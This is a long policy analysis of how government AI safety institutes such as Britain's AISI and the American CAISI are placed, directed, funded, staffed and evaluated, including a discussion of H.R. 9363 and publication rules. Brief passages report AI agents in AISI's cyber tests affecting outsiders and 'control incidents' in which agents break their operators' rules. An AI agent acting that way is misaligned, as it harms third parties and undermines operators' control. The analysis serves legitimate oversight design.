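Research would probably slow down as well. A scientist who finds a better way to draw out a model's abilities can use it on the next model immediately. But a regulator that changes its test between two companies' launches has to explain why it treated them differently, so it may keep using the old test for another year.

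An institute with enforcement powers may also find it harder to work abroad. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI is well placed to be an "honest broker" in technical disputes, partly because it doesn't belong to either AI superpower. Foreign companies and governments would have more reason to doubt its neutrality if it could ban their products.

### Evidence from aviation and medicine

Aviation has long separated investigation from enforcement. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes and enforces the rules. Congress made the board fully independent in 1974 because it reasoned that the board would sometimes have to criticise the regulators. In 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the board urged the FAA to re-examine the assumptions about pilots'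 reactions that it had accepted when it certified the aircraft. Investigators inside the FAA would have had to find fault with their own employer to make that recommendation.

The disadvantage is that a regulator can take years to follow advice. TWA Flight 800 exploded near New York in July 1996, killing 230 people. That December, the board recommended measures to keep explosive vapour out of fuel tanks. The FAA did not issue its final rule until July 2008. Part of the delay came from the need to develop affordable technology, but an AI institute could hardly wait that long, because a new model may be out of date within a year.

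Aviation also provides evidence that people are more open with a body that can't punish them. In 1975 the FAA set up a scheme for pilots and others to report safety problems, but many didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports the following year. It still runs the scheme, and removes names before sharing the reports. AI developers have lawyers and large commercial secrets, which may make them even more careful than pilots about what they tell a regulator.

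In medicine, by contrast, the agency that assesses a product usually also decides whether to allow it. The US Food and Drug Administration employs the scientists who assess a new drug and also decides whether to approve it. This is closer to the invented case, because the decision comes before the public gets the product. But the drug company carries out most of the trials, and a standard review takes about ten months. Few AI developers would wait that long, and by then attackers might have an open model that could do the same things.

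Together, these examples support putting scientific assessors inside the body that decides on a release, and keeping a separate organisation that can investigate freely and criticise the decision afterwards. They don't show that a government has to choose between a powerless institute and one that does everything.

### Connecting the test to a decision

For a country like Britain, the committee's separation of roles is probably the better choice, provided the regulator has a few technical staff and can act quickly. Ministers would set the threshold in advance and publish at least its general terms. If a model appeared to cross it, the institute would have to notify the regulator within a day. The regulator could then order a hold of, say, 30 days without first proving that the developer had broken the law.

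In the invented case, the hold would begin on day two and end on day 32, four days after the new filters were ready. If the developer's 15% proved to be the better estimate, the regulator could lift the hold early. It would need to give reasons, and the developer should have a quick right of appeal. Temporary holds would still make developers somewhat more guarded with the institute, because they would know its results were going to the regulator. The institute could reduce this by separating tests that count towards the threshold from joint research on safeguards, and by agreeing with the developer beforehand which is which.

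A country whose orders apply only within its borders should expect less from a hold. It can delay domestic sales, refuse to buy the model for public services, and use the time to prepare hospitals and police while its allies try to persuade the developer's home government to act.

The human-centred mission needs much less new law in many cases. If a field test shows that a benefits assistant refuses eligible people, the minister in charge of the benefits agency can tell staff to stop using it.

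## Choosing who directs the institute and what it publishes

A minister who can tell a benefits agency to stop using a faulty AI assistant can often redirect the institute that tested it just as quickly. The speed depends on the institute's place in government and its legal duties, which also affect what it publishes.

### Five places to put an institute

| Place | Who chooses the director | Who can change the mission, and how fast | Staff and data within reach |
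|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry directorate (Britain) | The department, under civil service rules | A minister, in a day | Officials, other ministries and, with clearance, secret material |
| Standards agency (United States) | The commerce secretary | The secretary, in a day | Measurement scientists, with secrets held by partner agencies |
| University or research consortium (Singapore, France) | The host or the member bodies | The ministry that pays, usually when it renews the funding | Academics and their laboratories, but few secrets unless a security agency belongs |
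| Arm's-length body | A minister, often with a board or a parliamentary committee | The legislature, over months or years, if a statute sets the mission | Its own recruits, and data that other bodies agree to share |
| Head of government's office | The head of government | The head of government, in a day | In principle any ministry's, but few staff of its own |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate within a government department. Peter Kyle, the minister it answered to, needed only a speech and a press release to change its name and remit in 2025. AISI later described the result as "a clearer, more focused remit". Its leaders could hardly have criticised the change in public, since they worked for Kyle.

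Being close to ministers also has advantages. In December 2025 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. She could therefore tell the prime minister about a worrying result the same day. But someone who helps make AI policy may hesitate to publish evidence that the policy isn't working.

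The American institute was set up inside NIST, the standards agency, which has its own procedures for reviewing publications before release. Politicians still choose the people in charge. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, spoke of the leaders "we've selected" for the institute.

Singapore's institute is part of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. France's, created in early 2025, links existing public bodies, including the computer science institute Inria and the national cyber security agency, without forming a new legal entity. Researchers at such institutes expect to publish, and a minister can't easily replace a professor over an awkward paper. But the director of a consortium may have little authority over people whom another organisation employs, which is a problem when a developer offers a new model and wants results in three weeks.

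An arm's-length body belongs to the state, but ministers don't run its daily work. A law can give such a body strong protection. For example, the chancellor needs the consent of a House of Commons committee to appoint or dismiss the chair of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts. An AI institute with this protection would probably find it harder to get information from the rest of government. Each request for intelligence or hospital data might need an agreement between two organisations, whereas a directorate could start with a phone call.

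The head of government's office can get other ministries to cooperate, and its testers would have direct access to the person who makes the largest decisions. But they would also work for a politician who needs to make announcements and win elections. The American centre has moved some way in this direction.

### The American centre in 2026

The US centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had three heads between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, held the post for only days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned three months later.

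The administration did not disclose why Fall left, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a department official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while continuing to run NIST, and by November the centre still had no permanent leader.

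In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI action plan. A secretary can therefore change the conditions under which testers access a model, as well as the wording of their mission.

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in June that officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the president's executive order on AI security. White House officials had also told it to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. Hindustan Times carries the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing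 Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied by praising Cairncross and calling the president's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort", but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

Some of the centre's work still came out during the halt. On 17 July NIST released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed later that month and covered another Chinese model, which its developer was about to make downloadable. In October the centre and two security agencies issued guidance on AI incidents. AP's November statement that the centre had stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad if taken literally.

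Both July assessments covered models from China. Under its original name, the centre had also reported on a joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart, and NIST still lists that report among its older news. Officials may have exempted foreign models from the halt or decided case by case. No instruction has been published, so outsiders can't tell which reports the halt covered or whether it still applies.

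The Information reported plans to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA on 12 October. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. Six months earlier, in the month the centre lost its first director, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage it. In November two former officials described a looser arrangement to AP, saying the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither account shows that the centre has formally left the Commerce Department.

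The White House official who spoke to The Information blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. There is some evidence of this. A national security memo in June left the centre out of its section on AI threats, and Gold Eagle, a July programme for coordinating reports of software flaws, named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the centre. Supporters of the move also told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

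But more people now have a say in AI testing. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the president chose Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. Four senior officials might now give the centre instructions, as Clayton joins Lutnick, Cairncross and Kratsios. If they disagree about publishing a test, an acting director who also runs another agency is in a weak position to insist on publication.

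By October the centre had been renamed CAISSI, which includes "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists essentially the same six tasks that Lutnick set in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". It mentions the White House science office only as one of several bodies the centre should coordinate with. A developer who read that page in November could not have learned from it who was directing the tests.

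### What H.R. 9363 would put into law

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would write the centre and its duties into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, but Congress has yet to pass it. The text before the committee, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation". That would be the fourth name in about three years, and the text doesn't cover what would happen to the existing centre's staff or agreements.

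The centre would measure risks from AI, including risks to national and economic security, help companies and agencies share information about those risks, and support American leadership in AI. These duties mostly combine security with competitiveness. The director would test American systems and those of foreign adversaries, support voluntary standards, and check whether companies adopt them. The tests could be classified, whereas the centre is currently tasked with leading only unclassified ones.

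The text would let the director test "any relevant artificial intelligence system", but it does not name loss of control or effects on people's rights. The director would have 180 days to define which systems the law covers, in coordination with other agencies, and could update the definition later. This discretion is sensible in a law about a fast-moving technology, though a director with little interest in a risk could leave that risk out.

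Under the bill, the commerce secretary would appoint a director with suitable experience. The director would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so the bill would not have saved Burns's job. But it would guarantee the director a place in any interagency White House process on AI policy and allow them to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Those two rights would address the coordination problem without moving any testers to the White House.

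**Publication and consent.** The director could publish evaluations but would not be required to. Information that a developer gives the centre could become public only with the developer's consent and would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The consent rule may not cover test scores, because the centre produces them itself. But a report on an unreleased model would almost inevitably use information from the developer, such as a description of the safeguards, and the developer's lawyers could claim a veto over the whole report.

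The centre does not need anyone's consent to report on a Chinese model it has downloaded. The bill would therefore make it easier to publish the faults of Chinese models than those of American ones, which would reinforce the centre's recent pattern.

Under the bill, no federal, state, local or tribal government could use information a developer shared with the centre to regulate the developer's related activities. This goes well beyond the separate clause that denies the centre any regulatory power. If the bill had been law in June, Anthropic could have challenged an export control that relied on information it had given the centre. A court would have had to decide whether export controls count as regulation under this clause. The Commerce Department could still have acted on a warning from someone else.

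Developers would probably speak more frankly with this protection. But officials who received a serious warning might be unable to use it in regulation until they could prove the same fault with other evidence. A narrower rule could protect trade secrets and unfinished safeguards while letting a regulator use evidence of an immediate danger to life.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice what the centre receives now. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. Roll Call reports that Obernolte himself called the money insufficient. He proposed $100 million a year and no cap on experts, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

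The law would expire five years after enactment. If the president signed it in late December 2026, the centre would lose its legal basis in late December 2031, about nine months before its authorised funding ran out. Until then, the secretary would have to report to Congress every year on the centre's budget, goals and measures of progress, which would give members a regular chance to ask why it had stopped publishing. Members had already begun asking in August 2026, but three months later AP had no explanation to report.

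### What to publish, and when

Full publication means releasing the method, the scores and enough detail for others to check them, as CAISI largely did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI lost little cooperation by doing so, since it didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test the model. An institute that published everything about an unreleased model might not be given access to the developer's next one, and publishing a working method for bypassing safeguards would help attackers until the developer blocked it.

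A summary can leave out both the dangerous details and the company's name. For example, an institute could report how long the safeguards on two systems lasted in testing without identifying either system. Researchers and ministers would learn how much safeguards vary, and neither developer would be embarrassed. But a hospital choosing between the two systems couldn't tell which had the stronger safeguards, and the developer with the weaker ones would feel no pressure from its customers.

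Delayed publication is common in software security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline gives the maker time to fix the flaw and a reason to do it promptly. AI institutes could use the same rule for faults in safeguards. The rule works less well for dangerous capabilities, because a developer can't always remove a skill from a model in 90 days, and some instructions for making weapons should never be published.

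Private reports are quickest to arrange and may do the most to improve the model being tested. According to CyberScoop, British and American government researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The public learned of this from the companies' own blog posts. That is better than no disclosure, but each company could decide when to publish and which faults to include.

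The right choice therefore depends on the finding. A sensible default would be to disclose immediately that a test took place, tell the developer everything, and publish the main result once the developer has repaired the fault or after 90 days, whichever comes first. Staff would permanently withhold only details that would help an attacker. The director should decide on any exceptions and record a reason and a review date for each. Under this rule, Cairncross could still have asked for a delay on security grounds, but the centre would have had to acknowledge it.

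There is a case for giving security officials more control. A hostile state could use a detailed report on a model's hacking skills to decide which model to steal, and testers may not know what intelligence agencies know about that state. This justifies a security review before publication, with a deadline of perhaps two weeks, but not withholding every result on American models. A foreign intelligence service would learn little from most of those results that it couldn't find out by using the models.

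An institute also has to decide what to disclose about its own accidents. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) summarises an August statement in which AISI disclosed what agents in its cyber tests had done to outsiders. The disclosure gave critics a reason to question AISI's competence, but it also let other testers check their own environments for the same weakness. People also have more reason to believe an institute's reassuring results if it publishes embarrassing ones.

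The American guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) recommends the same openness for developers. The last two of its ten practices are to notify the government and to share information publicly. Companies will find it easier to ignore the practice of sharing publicly if the centre that helped to write it keeps its own findings private.

Publishing findings is also one way a government tester can add something when companies hire their own evaluators. Logan Koepke of the civil rights non-profit Upturn asked AP what role government testing plays in that situation. A company can limit a private evaluator's access and end the arrangement. If an official institute has a right to publish, the company can't suppress its findings in the same way. Without that right, it is harder to justify having taxpayers pay for a second set of confidential reports.

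### Protecting a mission without freezing it

Institutes can survive political change without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that President Trump repealed the Biden order behind the US institute within hours of taking office in January 2025. The institute continued, although most of its staff were still on probation, and so easy to dismiss, when the new administration began cutting the federal workforce. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributes its survival that spring to pressure from Congress, the staff's expertise and support from the technology industry.

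This is an uncomfortable way to survive, because an institute that needs AI companies to defend it has a reason not to upset them. In June 2026 OpenAI again argued for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities. The company may sincerely want competent government testers, and it may also prefer them to an intelligence agency. A secure legal basis would let the centre's staff worry less about the company's motives.

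British and American proposals would fix different weaknesses. In November 2024 Kyle promised a law that would turn the British institute into an arm's-length body. Two years later it is still a directorate, and a minister can quickly narrow its remit. H.R. 9363 would establish the American centre in law and authorise a larger budget, but its director would be as easy to dismiss as before. Obernolte's $100 million would pay for many more tests but wouldn't ensure that anyone outside government could read the results.

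For Britain, an arm's-length body with a protected director would be the better long-term design, particularly if a separate regulator comes to rely on its evidence. The change would take up managers' time for perhaps a year, and Leung could hardly hold a senior post in an independent institute while advising the prime minister. Ministers could get some of the benefit sooner by publishing a commitment to let AISI's directors decide what to release and to take any change to its remit to Parliament, with reasons. A later minister could break that commitment, but would have to do so openly.

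A statutory basis doesn't necessarily guarantee that an institute will survive. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, lists duties for an AI safety institute, including risk analysis and research on evaluation methods. But Article 12 only permits the science minister to run such an institute and doesn't require it. The duties are therefore harder to change than those of the British institute, though the government could still close the South Korean institute without a new law.

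Too much detail can keep an institute from working on new risks. The committee's text for H.R. 9363 names seven threats to AI systems, all concerning attacks or leaks, such as tampering with a model or extracting its data. Six weeks after that text, AISI disclosed what the agents in its own tests had done, and by October the American centre was writing guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent breaks its operator's rules without being told to. The director could probably have done this work under the bill's general clauses, but if the list had been closed, the centre might have had to wait for Congress to act.

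If AISI's February estimate held for the bill's full five years, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would double about 13 times. The trend isn't reliable over that long a period, but the possibility of such rapid change is a good reason to keep particular models, tests and attack methods out of a statute. The parts that need protection change much more slowly. They include the institute's existence, the rules for appointing and dismissing its director, and the duty to publish unless there is a recorded reason not to. Ministers can publicly revise the list of priority risks each year.

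The five-year end date in H.R. 9363 would usefully force Congress to reconsider the whole arrangement, but it would also let opponents close the centre by blocking a vote. A compulsory review after five years would still make Congress reconsider, but the centre would continue unless Congress voted to end it.

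## Writing the charter, dividing the staff and measuring results

An institute can carry out only as much of its charter as its staff have time for. Published budgets give a rough idea of how much work the staff can do, though some cover one year and others several.

### What institutes have to spend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, or less than £660,000 for each of them. That figure is much higher than a salary because the budget also covers costs such as computing and administrative staff. It doesn't include AISI's priority access to public supercomputing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, so it understates the institute's resources.

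HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the extra £120 million for AISI as a single sum. If AISI spends it all in one year, its budget will nearly triple to £186 million. If it spends the money evenly over four years, its annual budget will rise to £96 million. A manager can hire permanent staff if the money is spread over four years, but should probably buy computing time if it is all spent in one.

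Reports of the American budget differ even more. The US centre, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2026, appears with at least five different figures:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The centre's share of the money Congress provided for fiscal year 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same $10 million plus half of a two-year loan |
| $20 million | The yearly ceiling in H.R. 9363, which Congress has not passed |
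| $27 million | The administration's request for fiscal year 2027 |
| $55–56 million | All AI work at NIST, the centre's parent agency |

Congress gave the centre $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre also borrowed $10 million from a federal technology fund, to spend over two years. The instructions that came with the 2026 budget, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provide at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, with "up to" $10 million for the centre. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) mistakenly attributes the whole $55 million to the centre.

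AP puts the American budget at an eighth of the British one, while Transformer puts it at about a sixth, because AP leaves out the loan.

The $27 million is only a request. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) reports that it would pay for 34 new AI posts. The same request would cut NIST's total budget by 54%, although about two thirds of the cut comes from ending one-off projects chosen by Congress. The centre could therefore grow while losing some of the NIST colleagues it relies on.

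Smaller institutes often publish only a total for several years. Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year. Australia's A$29.9 million was a sum to establish its institute, not a yearly budget. Singapore launched the research centre that now houses its institute with S$50 million in 2022, and that money also covered subjects such as privacy. Japan's institute draws on twelve ministries and agencies, so its own budget would be a poor guide to how many people it can call on.

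### Sixty people for a year

Suppose an institute has 60 technical staff who each work 44 weeks a year, after holidays, sickness and training. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. At the British cost per person, the institute would need up to £40 million a year. It has 2,640 person-weeks to divide:

| Work | Number | Person-weeks each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier tests | 12 | 80 | 960 |
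| Field studies | 8 | 104 | 832 |
| Standards groups | 10 | 22 | 220 |
| Research | | | 628 |
| All work | | | 2,640 |

Then developers release twice as many frontier models as expected. Testing all 24 takes 1,920 person-weeks, which puts the plan 332 over the limit even with no research. Cancelling four field studies saves 416 person-weeks, which covers the gap but leaves only 84 for research, less than two people's time. The institute would get through the year, but with few new tests ready for the next generation of models.

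Yearly totals also don't show when the work arrives. A test that takes 80 person-weeks might occupy 16 people for five weeks, so four tests at once would need 64 people. If the 24 models arrive independently at a steady average rate of two a month, the Poisson distribution gives about an 84% chance that at least one month of the year brings four or more. Real releases may cluster more, because companies respond to their rivals.

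Staff turnover also reduces the time available for work. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the American centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", since they could easily earn more in private companies. If a tour lasts two years, about 30 of the 60 staff leave each year. With a three-month gap before each replacement starts, the centre would lose 11 working weeks per post, or 330 a year in all, which is more than four frontier tests take.

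The institute could save time by testing in stages. A light test of all 24 models at 10 person-weeks each would take 240 person-weeks. Spending another 70 on each of the ten most worrying models would bring the total to 940, slightly less than the original 12 full tests would take. However, a light test might miss something serious in one of the other 14 models.

If the institute keeps doing full tests, the right cuts depend on its mission. Each of these plans fits within 2,640 person-weeks:

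| Mission | Frontier tests | Field studies | Standards groups | Person-weeks for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-risk | 24 | 2 | 5 | 402 |
| Human-centred | 12 | 8 | 10 | 628 |
| Security | 18 | 4 | 4 | 696 |
| Standards and competitiveness | 12 | 4 | 20 | 824 |

The frontier-risk institute tests every new model and gives up most of its field studies. The human-centred institute keeps its plan and leaves 12 models untested, because a rush of new models has little effect on the benefits office it is studying.

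The security institute skips the six models its opponents are least likely to use and spends most of its research time on threat assessments for the police and intelligence agencies. The standards institute doubles the number of standards groups and works on measurement methods. It keeps 12 frontier tests, mainly so that the people writing its guidance have recent testing experience.

### Sharing the work between countries

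A national institute with 12 technical staff has 528 person-weeks a year, enough for six tests of frontier models and little else. It would do better to specialise and rely on partners for other work.

The main forum for this is the international network of institutes. Governments agreed on the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the network first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members including Kenya and the European Union. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suits the group because its members can agree on how to measure a model's error rate even though they disagree about what AI policy should achieve.

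The members have also run joint tests, including a 2025 exercise on AI agents. That year Singapore's institute also led a test in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. A Kenyan tester can tell whether an answer in Kiswahili is dangerous or just badly translated, which a larger institute in London or Washington may find hard.

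This suggests that a small institute should specialise in work that its partners would do badly or not at all, such as work on its country's languages, public services or an important national industry. With 528 person-weeks, it could run three field studies (312) and join three standards groups (66). The remaining 150 would go on joint tests and on replicating some of its partners' results.

Replicating results is worth the time because partners can make the same mistakes. If ten institutes use the same software and questions, a flaw in either affects all ten results, so their agreement is weak evidence that the results are correct. A small institute that writes its own questions for one test in ten may find a flaw that affects all of them.

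The network can only partly make up for what a small institute lacks. Members can usually share methods, but an agreement with a developer may forbid them from sharing results. An ally can also lose its own access, as Britain did in September 2026. A small country should ask each partner in advance which results it will pass on and how quickly, and plan for some not to arrive.

Larger institutes also have to plan staff time for helping others. The British prime minister's office has promised that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Smaller institutes may benefit from this work, but the British staff who do it have to put other work aside.

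### Three model charters

A charter should let a manager decide which of two projects to cancel without asking a minister. The following drafts are short enough to publish on one page, though founders would need to adjust the numbers.

A frontier-risk institute could use this one:

> The institute finds and measures severe risks to the public from the most capable AI models, before release wherever possible. A risk is severe if it could kill hundreds of people or stop an essential service across the country. The institute tests what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. It reports any result that crosses a published risk threshold to the developer and the responsible authority within one day. When staff time runs short, the institute cuts back standards work first, then field studies unrelated to severe risks. It always spends at least 15% of technical staff time building new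 tests.

The definition of "severe" will produce some hard cases, such as an AI system that ruins thousands of people financially without killing anyone. But if the charter leaves the word undefined, each new director can define it differently. The 15% minimum prevents the institute from spending all its time running tests that models already pass. In the plan above, it would protect 396 of the 402 person-weeks left for research.

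A human-centred institute needs a different order of cuts:

> The institute studies how AI systems in real use affect people's safety, rights and welfare. It gives priority to uses that affect many people, where mistakes are serious or hard to reverse and no other public body can test the system. It consults the people affected before it designs a study, reports separately on groups whose results an average could hide, and sends each result to the body that can correct the fault. When staff time runs short, the institute cuts tests of unreleased models first, then standards work. It finishes any field study that members of the public have joined, unless continuing would harm them.

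The last sentence matters because a field study loses much of its value if it stops halfway. Claimants who gave their time would get nothing for it, and the agency would have no answer. A frontier team loses much less if it abandons a test after a week.

A combined institute needs minimum shares as well as an order of cuts, because urgent work will otherwise take over:

> The institute tests the most capable AI models for severe risks and studies how AI systems affect people in real use. Neither task may replace the other. Frontier tests may use up to 55% of technical staff time, while field studies receive at least 20% and research at least 15%. When staff time runs short, the institute first cuts research to its minimum, then field studies to theirs, and then standards work. After that, it leaves some new models untested and publishes their names once they are on the market.

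If releases doubled, this charter would allow 18 frontier tests, six field studies and eight standards groups, with 400 person-weeks for research. Six new models would go untested. At 80 person-weeks a test, testing them would take the time of 11 people. Ministers may dislike publishing a list of the untested models, but it would show them what more money would buy.

Fixed shares can also cause harm. If a model were helping criminals attack hospitals, its testers shouldn't have to stop because they had reached their 55% limit. The minister could suspend the limits for up to three months, provided they told the legislature why. After a second suspension in the same year, it would make more sense to change the charter.

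### Why counts mislead

Institutes usually report how much they have done. In its annual report, DSIT (2026), then AISI's parent department, said AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) credits the American centre with more than 40 evaluations. These figures don't show whether the American centre, with a sixth of the money, did more work than AISI, because one counts models and the other counts evaluations, and a single model can go through several evaluations.

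The number of tests is also easy to raise. The 960 person-weeks needed for 12 full tests is enough for 96 light ones. If ministers rewarded the number of tests, the director would have a reason to switch to light tests even if the institute missed more dangers as a result.

A count also doesn't show whether anyone was safer. Hansard records a complaint by the MP Anneliese Dodds that AISI's pre-release analysis did not stop the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. A total of 30 models tested would have been the same whether or not Grok had produced them. AISI's mandate was partly responsible for the failure, since AISI couldn't have blocked Grok's release even if it had predicted every image.

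The opposite mistake is to choose an outcome that the institute can hardly affect. DSIT placed AISI's work under the heading "technology you can trust" and gave that heading only one key indicator, the share of adults who had recently encountered potentially harmful content online. Even an excellent test of a model's knowledge of biology would not change that figure, which could shift a lot if social media companies moderated posts differently.

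### Indicators that can fail

A useful indicator must be able to show that the institute did badly. The director should publish each indicator in advance, along with the result that would count as failure.

| Indicator | What to record | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Faults fixed before release | Serious faults found, and whether the repair survived a second test | Outsiders soon find serious faults of a kind the institute tested for |
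| Decisions changed | What officials or developers planned before the result and did after it | A year in which no result could have changed a decision |
| Predictions | The probability of named incidents by a fixed date | Forecasts less accurate than a simple guess |
| Methods reused | Outside teams that repeated a test, and their results | Nobody repeats the tests, or others get very different answers |
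| Harm reduced | Outcomes for people before and after a repair | No more improvement than in similar places without the repair |

Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI, but none credited to CAISI, in the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. This is some evidence that the British tests were more useful to those developers, but it is weakened by the fact that the companies decide what to include and that both had previously credited American government testers with finding vulnerabilities.

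The number of faults found is also hard to interpret without knowing how many there were. An institute can estimate the total by having two teams test the same safeguards separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all faults, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25 different faults, so about five remain. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults and miss the difficult ones.

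One measure of an institute is whether its findings influence decisions. The American centre appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the company took it offline in June 2026, but Transformer reports that the results had little influence on the export controls. There is better evidence of influence for AISI's November letter, which the prime minister quoted when he called for an international agreement, though he might have made the same call without it. Judging influence fairly requires asking officials, before they see a result, what they intend to do. A reassuring result can also be valuable if a bad one would have changed their plans.

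Forecasters often score predictions with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an institute forecasts whether each of ten kinds of incident will occur, and two do. Giving each a 20% chance would score 0.16, while giving 80% to the two that occurred and 5% to the others would score 0.01.

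If the institute predicts an attack and the developer fixes the vulnerability, the attack doesn't happen and the forecast looks wrong. Staff should therefore make two predictions, one assuming the developer fixes the vulnerability and one assuming it doesn't. To score them, staff also need to know which incidents occurred. A parliamentary question in March 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament, concerned how AISI receives systematic information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure. Britain still had no mandatory reporting of AI incidents that November, so a forecast of no attack could look accurate because a company hadn't reported one.

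**Methods.** Download counts are weak evidence that a testing tool works. An institute has better evidence if a second institute repeats a test on the same model and gets nearly the same score.

**Harm.** In the earlier benefits example, the assistant made wrong decisions for 12% of 10,000 claimants. If the agency repairs the assistant and the rate falls to 6%, 600 fewer people get a wrong decision. The institute shouldn't claim credit for all 600 if errors also fell in offices that hadn't yet received the repair.

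These indicators suit some missions better than others. A human-centred institute can measure harm reduced quite directly. A minister who judged a frontier-risk institute the same way would close it, because it can't count the pandemics it prevented. It has to rely more on faults, decisions and predictions.

### Drift, capture and duplication

Mission drift is a change in what the institute does that nobody has openly decided on. The simplest way to detect it is to check every three months whether staff time matches the charter. If the charter reserves at least 20% of staff time for field studies and they have had 9% for half a year, the institute has drifted.

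An earlier warning sign would be a longer list of tasks with no record of what work stopped or who joined to do the extra work. In autumn 2026, the British government asked AISI to help plan for emergencies, support other countries and draft international standards. Each request was reasonable, and the extra £120 million may pay for all of them.

Comparing an institute's budget with its work can also reveal mission drift. The American budget request for 2027 included $5 million for CAISI to focus on "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models", according to the House Science Committee. Within three months of that request, officials had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. If Congress provides the money, it should ask what the centre published with it.

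An institute is captured when it starts to serve the interests of those it should be checking. This can happen without bribery, for example when staff soften a report because they want access to the next model. An institute can look for capture by keeping every draft and counting how often a developer's comments softened a finding without adding new evidence. Naming only foreign companies when reporting faults is also a bad sign.

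Many of the best testers have worked for developers. AISI lists former OpenAI and Google DeepMind team leaders among its senior staff. Excluding them would leave an institute with much less expertise, and the White House's removal of a former Anthropic researcher as head of CAISI shows how disruptive such exclusions can be. A better rule would bar staff from testing their former employer's models for two years and require them to sell any shares.

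Gifts from AI companies need similar care. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice what the government is giving it, according to HM Treasury. The lab is separate from AISI, and the credits may help it detect outbreaks sooner. But AISI tests both companies' models, and ministers may be slower to act on a bad result if the lab could lose its credits as a result. The government should publish the terms and make sure the companies can't withdraw the credits in response to a test.

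Duplication is a growing risk in Britain because the same budget funded several other bodies whose work is close to AISI's. *Budget Bytes*, by the British technology trade association techUK, lists the biosecurity lab, a £70 million centre for finding cyber weaknesses and another £23 million for the AI Economics Institute. Professional Security's *Budget comments* adds a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents.

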